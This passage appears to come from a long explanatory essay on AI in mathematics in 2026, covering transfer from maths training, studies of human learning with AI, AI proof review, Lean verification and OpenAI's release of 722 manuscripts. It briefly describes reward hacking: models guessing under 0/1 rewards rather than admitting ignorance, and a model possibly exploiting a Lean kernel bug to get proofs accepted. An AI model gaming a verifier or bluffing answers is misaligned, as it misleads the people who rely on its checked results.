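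A narrower choice of strategies doesn't always hurt performance. On a planning task called BoxNet, training on mathematics raised Qwen's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. More often, especially in mathematics, the trained model did better than the original on the first attempt but solved fewer problems in 1,024 attempts.

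### From small models to frontier ones

All these models are far smaller than those behind the results of 2026, so the findings may not apply to the larger models.

Most of these studies use Qwen models, so they may exaggerate how easily practice at other tasks improves mathematics. Cheng, Hao and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had found that even random or deliberately wrong rewards could raise Qwen's mathematics scores, while such rewards worked much less well on other families of models.

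Model size could also matter. The pattern of transfer was much the same at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is mildly reassuring. But Cheng, Hao and colleagues also compared models with and without reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at AIME problems. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, while the untrained 32-billion-parameter model never did. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach large models things it can't teach small ones.

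The practice material is a bigger limitation. These models trained on questions with short answers, which a model can get right even when its reasoning is faulty. None of the small models in these studies trained on the long proofs that Bubeck has in mind, so the strongest form of his argument has not been tested publicly. The studies do refute the broader idea that practice at mathematics reliably makes a model better at everything else.

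OpenAI could test the strong version by training two copies of a large model, one with mathematics and one with an equal amount of other material instead. That would be expensive, and the company has little commercial reason to leave mathematics out of a model it plans to sell.

### What mathematics does for people

Bubeck also argues for transfer by pointing to schools, which teach mathematics in the belief that it trains pupils to think logically. Psychologists have been testing that belief for more than a century.

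In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of paper rectangles until they were much better at it. Their estimates of larger areas and other shapes improved much less. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements. In 1924 he published a study of more than 8,000 American high-school pupils, who took a reasoning test at the start and end of a school year. Which subjects they had studied made little difference to how much they improved. Thorndike thought subjects such as mathematics and Latin had a reputation for making people good thinkers mainly because good thinkers chose to take them.

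A more recent study is kinder to mathematics. Nina Attridge and Matthew Inglis (2013), in *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, followed English students who had just started a year of optional mathematics or English literature. They tested how the students reasoned from rules such as "if the letter is A, then the number is 3". Such a rule invites four inferences:

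- The letter is A, so the number is 3. This is valid.
- The number is 3, so the letter is A. This is a fallacy, because other letters might also go with 3.
- The letter is not A, so the number is not 3. This is a fallacy for the same reason.
- The number is not 3, so the letter is not A. This is valid, though many people find it hard.

Over the year, the mathematics students' reasoning changed more than that of the literature students, although nobody had taught them this kind of logic. They got better at rejecting the fallacies but not at accepting the last inference, which is logically valid. They moved towards what psychologists call a "defective" reading of the rule, in which the rule is irrelevant unless the letter is A. This reading is good enough for most proofs, where one assumes the "if" part and works forwards.

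A year of mathematics seemed to improve students' reasoning outside mathematics, but only partly, and in a skill very close to what proofs require. The students had chosen their subjects, so those who chose mathematics might have improved without it. If Bubeck's analogy holds, models should make modest gains in tasks that closely resemble mathematics and little elsewhere. That is roughly what happened with the small models, though a year of lessons is so different from a model's million attempts that the agreement may be a coincidence.

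### Is mathematics too tidy?

Another objection is that mathematics may be so unusual that even superhuman skill in it would be weak evidence of ability in ordinary work. This objection doesn't depend on how models learn.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, describes AI's abilities as a jagged frontier, with mathematics among the areas where it is strongest. Three years earlier, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, had asked him whether a model that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark for AI to pass, and Patel now concedes that he was right.

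Patel thinks people credit too much of AI's progress in mathematics to its checkable answers. It is also easy to check whether an AI agent has ordered a parcel or booked an event, yet progress at using websites has been slow. He argues that such tasks lack "grindability". A model can attempt the same theorem a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, so any difference in the results must come from what the model did. But a shopping site blocks a thousand simultaneous bots, and a new business can't be restarted from the same point, with its market changing in the meantime. Patel calls this a naive theory from someone outside the AI companies, but it matches how GRPO works, which is by comparing a group of attempts at the same problem.

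Sanderson adds that a program could keep extending Lean's library of formal mathematics unsupervised for ten years, which hardly any other field allows. But not everything in mathematics is easy to check. Évariste Galois's ideas about symmetry in the early nineteenth century took decades to win acceptance. Patel suggests that their worth wasn't fully tested until physics and cryptography used them about a hundred years later, which is too long to wait for a reward in a training run.

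Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs as a route to AGI, applied the objection to OpenAI's hundreds of results the day after their release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) writes that the model could be a legitimate step towards AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a checkable field, "with no generality whatsoever". He complains that OpenAI disclosed too little about the model and its training for anyone to tell which.

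He is right about the disclosure. The suggestion that Lean explains the success is weaker, since OpenAI's team won its 2025 Olympiad gold without formal verification tools. Leech and colleagues also found that the October results cover most major areas of mathematics and that only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples. But this breadth doesn't answer Marcus's question, which is about fields outside mathematics.

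The best reply is that work in other fields is becoming easier to check. Programmers already test code automatically, and software is where AI agents have made their clearest progress outside mathematics. Physics Today interviewed Ken Ono, a mathematician who left the University of Virginia for the startup Axiom, and reports that tools for checking proofs could also verify code written by AI. Harmonic, Math Inc and Google DeepMind have similar plans. Ono owns shares in Axiom, so he has a financial stake in this working. Even a verified program is still useless if somebody specified the wrong task. Patel mentions another approach, in which DeepSeek trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and another to check the grader. The same method might work for legal memos or business plans.

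It might also fail there. Sanderson observes that models seem to be good at judging which of two essays is better, but are still poor writers. If training needed only a reliable judge, models should already write well.

Sanderson also considers when success in mathematics would be evidence of ability in other work. A model might prove a famous conjecture by noticing a link between two fields it knows well. An LLM's breadth of knowledge would help with that, but it has little to do with the work of, say, a video editor. If the proof instead required a whole new theory, he would be surprised if such a powerful ability were limited to mathematics. His example was the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude have since found a proof, but it is too long for readers to tell easily which kind it is.

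### Other fields in 2026

Mathematics is ahead partly because it has so many well-stated problems to try. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) set out to collect open research problems from all disciplines. Of the 12,151 they found, 93.4% are in mathematics, compared with 339 problems in physics and 285 in computer science. Biologists and historians also have plenty of open questions, but they seldom publish them as lists of precise statements. The benchmark built from this collection contains only mathematics because it uses Lean to mark answers.

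Some people who helped build today's models doubt that the same methods will work in the laboratory. Liam Fedus, who used to run post-training research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials science and chemistry research at Google DeepMind, founded Periodic Labs to automate discovery in the physical sciences. The introduction to *Building an AI Physicist* (Midha, Fedus and Cubuk, 2025) credits scaling with the progress up to GPT-5 Pro but calls for "a different approach" to physics. The introduction comes from the investment firm a16z, and founders of a new company have a reason to distinguish it from rivals. Even so, Fedus and Cubuk have founded a company on the view that OpenAI's general methods are not enough on their own.

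AI has produced valuable results in other sciences. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day ones, AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). But these are specialised systems that learned from weather records and breast scans, so they are evidence that AI can advance a science without first becoming good at proofs.

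A general-purpose model offers a better test of Bubeck's expectation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had language models control a simulated robot on ten tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials. Controlling a robot is very different from mathematics, and the result is impressive for a model built around text. It supports the idea that general training works in many fields, but it is not evidence that mathematics made the difference.

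Experimental research on AI shows the contrast most clearly, because some of it has a clear score and some doesn't. In August 2026 Anthropic had AI agents work on ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report that the agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. The agents could try something, measure the fault again and keep what worked.

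The same month, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) published *TASTE*, which tests research judgement without any such feedback. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the one it thinks experts preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty, so even the best score was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is small and covers only one subject, and people don't always agree with the experts either, but it showed no visible improvement in this kind of judgement after months of rapid progress in mathematics.

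The practical value of the new mathematics is also still to come. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct use for any of OpenAI's October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he argues that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics eventually advances science and technology. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could put some of them to practical use. History supports him, but the benefit would come from the theorems themselves, not from any general skill the model gained by proving them.

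The mathematical habit that Bubeck most wants to see spread is refusing to build on a claim that might be false. Artificial Analysis tests something close to this by asking models factual questions and allowing them to decline. Its "hallucination rate" counts only the questions a model didn't get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. GPT-6.2 Astra is very capable and strong in science, but its rate in November 2026 was 59%. In late October the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

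The large gap between companies suggests that this habit depends more on how they train their models than on how good the models are at mathematics. Simple checkable rewards may make it worse. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a 3-point penalty, the threshold rises to 75%.

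## What is left for human experts, and who checks the proofs?

When a model produces a guess instead of "I don't know," someone else has to find the wrong answers. In OpenAI's episode, Bubeck and Ryu assign that job to human experts, but they worry that fewer people will learn to do it.

### The speakers' warnings

Bubeck praises AI's progress but warns that people might hand it "the keys to the castle" and ask ChatGPT for simpler explanations instead of spending the weeks it takes to understand a result. Ryu already sees this in programming. He learned to program by struggling with a debugger, and he thinks it is "very dangerous" that university students no longer have to.

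Bubeck says expertise is now "even more valuable than it ever was", because he and his colleagues need their years of training to get results out of ChatGPT. He contrasts this with non-mathematicians on social media whose AI proofs ran to many tens of pages and turned out to be wrong. When Mayne mentions people who think science will no longer need scientists, both guests object and say they want more scientists than ever, as long as those scientists are very good at their craft.

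Yet a few minutes earlier Bubeck had forecast that in a year or two models could do more or less everything human researchers do. The two views are compatible because they are about different times. Experts may well have got more out of ChatGPT than other people did in April 2026, but if the forecast is right, that advantage could disappear before a student who starts a doctorate this year finishes it. Bubeck doesn't explain why expertise would keep its value after that.

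He thinks people's role is to choose the problems, since an AI doesn't suffer from our diseases and has no reason of its own to cure them. He also thinks they should remember that the point of science is to understand things, not to write ten times as many papers as their neighbours.

Bubeck himself says that OpenAI's models have become very good at asking questions, so the case for having people choose the problems has to rest on who ought to decide. Understanding is a safer reason to keep people involved, because nobody can understand a theorem on somebody else's behalf, but funders may not pay them to do it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the profession had this problem long before AI. In his terms, human understanding is the product of mathematics and theorems are only its "residue", but funders pay for the residue, which machines can now mass-produce.

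Bubeck's claim about training is hard to reconcile with the hobbyists who solved Erdős problems using public models. Liam Price never finished college but is a coauthor of the paper on problem 1196. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and almost completed a master's in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI".

But both still needed expertise. Price relied on mathematicians to check the proofs. Van Doorn works through the model's ideas, then simplifies and generalises them, and says his versions are easier to read than ChatGPT's. So finding some new proofs now takes much less training, but checking that they are right takes about as much as before. Bubeck is probably correct that most long AI proofs by outsiders fail, though he gives no figure, and nobody keeps a list of the failures.

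Professionals may also lose interest in the problems they are supposed to choose. Noga Alon has stopped trying to solve Erdős problems because he sees "no point anymore" now that AI can solve them. Van Doorn still works on them, for the same reason that people play the piano even though a machine could play it better.

### Practice with and without AI

Two randomised experiments have tested whether people learn less when AI does the work. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a chat program built on GPT-4, and a third group had a tutoring version instructed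 to give hints that teachers had helped to write, but not the full answer.

During practice, pupils with the plain chat program scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chat group did 17% worse than the pupils with only books. The tutor group did about as well as the pupils with only books, so it showed no measurable gain in learning despite its lead in practice. Many pupils had just asked the plain program for the answer. Its answers were right only about half the time, which may partly explain the lower exam scores. Today's models would rarely get school mathematics wrong, but that makes copying from them even more tempting.

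Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test on programmers for Anthropic, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, which everyone took without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was biggest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

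How they used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. People who let it write or fix everything averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or made sure they understood the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more. This is weak evidence, because each subgroup had only two to seven members and the more curious programmers may have chosen the better methods. But it fits Ryu's advice in the episode to ask ChatGPT follow-up questions about whatever you don't yet understand.

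Both experiments measured what beginners failed to learn in a few hours, in school mathematics and basic programming. Neither shows experts losing skills they already have. The results are still close to what Bubeck and Ryu fear, which is mainly that people will never do the hard work the two men did. The result on finding errors is the most worrying, because people need that skill to check AI's work.

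### Two hundred pages from a chatbot

Checking was slow even before AI. Ryu says a plausible 300-page proof by a respected mathematician takes years to verify, because several people have to read it, test the details and try to extend it. Sometimes a field accepts a proof and later finds a flaw that nobody can repair.

Thomas Bloom now sees many more papers of 100 to 200 pages from people who asked an AI to find the proof, check it and write it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he told Quanta Magazine. A hobbyist can produce a 150-page paper in an evening, but a referee would need about four working weeks to read it at an hour a page, which is quick for hard mathematics. A referee who knows that most such papers are wrong has little reason to start, so a correct one may go unread as well.

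Bubeck suggests that AI agents could check every submission and flag questionable parts, so that people have less to verify. He doesn't want anyone to accept a paper based only on an AI's review. Ryu is more hopeful and expects to be able to trust and build on a paper about a week after it appears. He says OpenAI's models have already found major mistakes in many published papers, but he doesn't say how many papers the company tested or how often the models flagged mistakes that weren't there.

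Published tests have had mixed results. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Guijin Son, Jiwoo Hong and colleagues (2025) gave models 83 papers from several sciences containing 91 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

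*To Err Is Human* (Federico Bianchi, Yongchan Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a much better result for a GPT-5-based checker tested on AI papers. Human experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes the checker flagged and confirmed 263, so about one in six was a false alarm. But most of the mistakes were minor, and machine-learning papers seldom contain the long proofs that Bloom is worried about. The result also isn't directly comparable with that of Son and colleagues, who checked the flagged mistakes against a fixed list instead of having people judge each one. Models have improved a great deal since both tests.

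Even a good AI reviewer would be better at rejecting proofs than at approving them. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 long AI proofs are wrong, and that the reviewer flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It flags 730 proofs, of which 720 are wrong. Of the 270 that pass, 180 are also wrong. These numbers are invented, but something similar happens whenever wrong proofs greatly outnumber right ones and the reviewer misses many of them. This supports Bubeck's more cautious version, in which AI raises doubts and people decide.

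### What Lean checks

Lean offers much stronger assurance. It breaks a proof into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, a hobbyist or a model, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the argument.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, recommends asking four questions before trusting such a proof, especially if an AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them:

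1. Does the statement in Lean say the same thing as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error?
3. Which axioms, or unproved assumptions, does the proof use? An author can add new ones, and an extra axiom could assume the very thing in question.
4. Does a second, independently written kernel accept the proof too? Lean's own kernel has had a bug that affected its soundness, and a model that earns rewards for accepted proofs might find the next one.

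Computers do most of the work on the last three, though it can take a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before he could confirm that the code compiled.

The first question is different because no program knows what the author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is about whole numbers greater than zero. Buzzard's post shows how easily someone could translate it into Lean as

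$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3,\quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

This statement is false, even though it looks right. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean will still accept it as a statement because it is grammatical, but will never accept a proof of it.

A translation that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author restricted $a$, $b$ and $c$ to positive numbers but also added $c \le a$ by mistake, the theorem would follow in one line, since $a^n + b^n > a^n \ge c^n$. Lean would accept that proof, but the proof wouldn't settle Fermat's problem.

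Any competent Lean user would notice either mistake in a two-line statement. But some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions that Lean's shared library doesn't yet contain. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, takes more than 10,000 lines in one attempt. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof makes a false translation very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a translation that is easier to prove than the original theorem.

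Artificial Wasteland, a small personal website, checked 26 of its own Lean files against the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. In this tiny sample, the site's descriptions of the theorems were a much bigger problem than the logic.

An author who formalises their own paper is well placed to avoid this, because they know what they meant to prove. Until recently, few had the time or the skill. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. Buzzard writes in his introduction to the post that he would probably not have believed this in 2024.

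### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

About 45% of the 722 manuscripts in the October release came with some Lean code, according to Xena. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript contains a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the translations were finished. He has no reason to think that the rest would fail his tests, but by mid-November nobody had run them systematically.

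OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on that construction. None of the three had Lean code. A complete formal proof would have exposed the error, since Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. OpenAI also repaired 14 other manuscripts, in part by correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Three withdrawals is a low number for a release of this size, but it reflects only the errors found in the first day.

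In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven experts on formal proof (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) agree that the release contains "astonishing and important mathematics". But they found most of the written papers "impenetrable", and say that many differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. They say the Lean version of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof leaves little doubt that the result is correct, but the written version is mostly incomprehensible.

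Avigad and colleagues warn that a formal proof isn't worth much if nobody uses it. In February Math, Inc. produced a machine-written formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. A team of mathematicians was already formalising those results, and found that cleaning up the company's code was more trouble than starting again. They threw it away and wrote their own, still using plenty of AI. Avigad and colleagues do praise two other AI results, OpenAI's on unit distances and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, because other mathematicians learned from both and built on them.

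Other critics objected to the closed model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that some mathematicians doubt they can build on the findings without access to the system that produced them. This objection is weaker for a proof than for most scientific claims. Collas points out that anyone can check a proof without the company's permission, whereas in other fields a sceptic needs an AI company to grant access before checking its work. But a proof doesn't show how the model chose its approach, how much help it had, or how often the same approach failed.

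The angriest response came from an association of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI. In a statement, the association called the release a display of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted the statement, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Tao may not agree with all of it, and his own lecture in July was much more measured.

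### The advisory group's recommendations

Before the release, and after more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the members take no money for the work and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from normal confidentiality.

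The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. On 29 September, a week before the release, it published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, that person should submit it to a journal and give talks about it, just as with any other paper. The rest of the advice is mainly for proofs that nobody understands yet. OpenAI followed some of it:

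| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Declined, because it sees such tests as important for developing scientific tools |
| Write readable papers and cite the sources of ideas | Promised better writing and citations in future releases |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and is exploring alternatives |
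| Publish the prompts, a reasoning summary, the time and the cost for each result | Published prompts and summaries for ten results, and estimates of computing use |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Included Lean code with about 45% of the manuscripts |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the lab chose the problems | Gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
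| Pay for efforts to understand the results, without directing them | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI says that it "drew on" the advice, which is fair. It did best on the requests that a company can meet with more computing, such as Lean proofs, and worst on those that would have meant waiting or giving up control. Falling short on readability is hard to excuse, because AGMAI had pointed out that a lab can easily make substantial improvements by prompting a model to rewrite its proofs in the usual style.

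### Who answers for a proof?

Ryu thinks that whoever controls an AI agent should take responsibility for its work, just as mathematicians answer for their own proofs and lose standing when they publish a wrong one. Concern for reputation gives people a good reason to check, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Ryu's own name was on the faulty extension of the Nesterov result, which he and Jang withdrew only after publication.

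The remedy also requires an author with a reputation to protect. Many hobbyists have no reputation in mathematics, and companies can avoid naming anyone. Quanta Magazine notes that the original unit distance paper lists its author only as "OpenAI". Collas also complains that the manuscripts for the ten August results don't identify the people who helped prepare them. OpenAI was right not to claim human authorship for a model's work, but readers who get stuck on a proof have no named person to contact.

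Professional bodies are trying to restore that link. The idea for the Leiden Declaration came from a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped organise it, told Leiden University (2026) that the group spent several months bringing together different views and agreed on the main points. According to the passage quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026), the declaration lets mathematicians decide whether and how to use AI, but also gives them a responsibility to keep the discipline flourishing. The University of Edinburgh's summary adds that it asks companies to meet the same standards as academic researchers.

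Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, sees "fantastic possibilities" in AI as an honest and competent research assistant. But she says in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that far more of what is going on is "a total mess where science itself is under attack". The declaration has no means of enforcement, so its effect depends on whether journals, employers and funders adopt its standards.

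arXiv, the server where mathematicians post most papers before peer review, can enforce its rules. Since January 2026, a university email address has no longer been enough for a newcomer to post there. They must also have an earlier paper on the server, or else find an established author to endorse them. This keeps out some unread proofs, but it filters authors, not arguments. An established professor can still post 200 pages that no one has read, while a hobbyist with a correct proof has to find a sponsor first. Price and Barreto's approach of finding experts to check a proof before publishing it would meet the rule's purpose, but it depends on experts having time to spare.

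At a summit at Harvard in October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry considered how to make that time. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the libraries of definitions. It also calls for universities to reward work besides proving theorems and to put the training of students and young researchers first. The participants accept that many of these changes may temporarily add to the workload of faculty, who would also have to read the new proofs.
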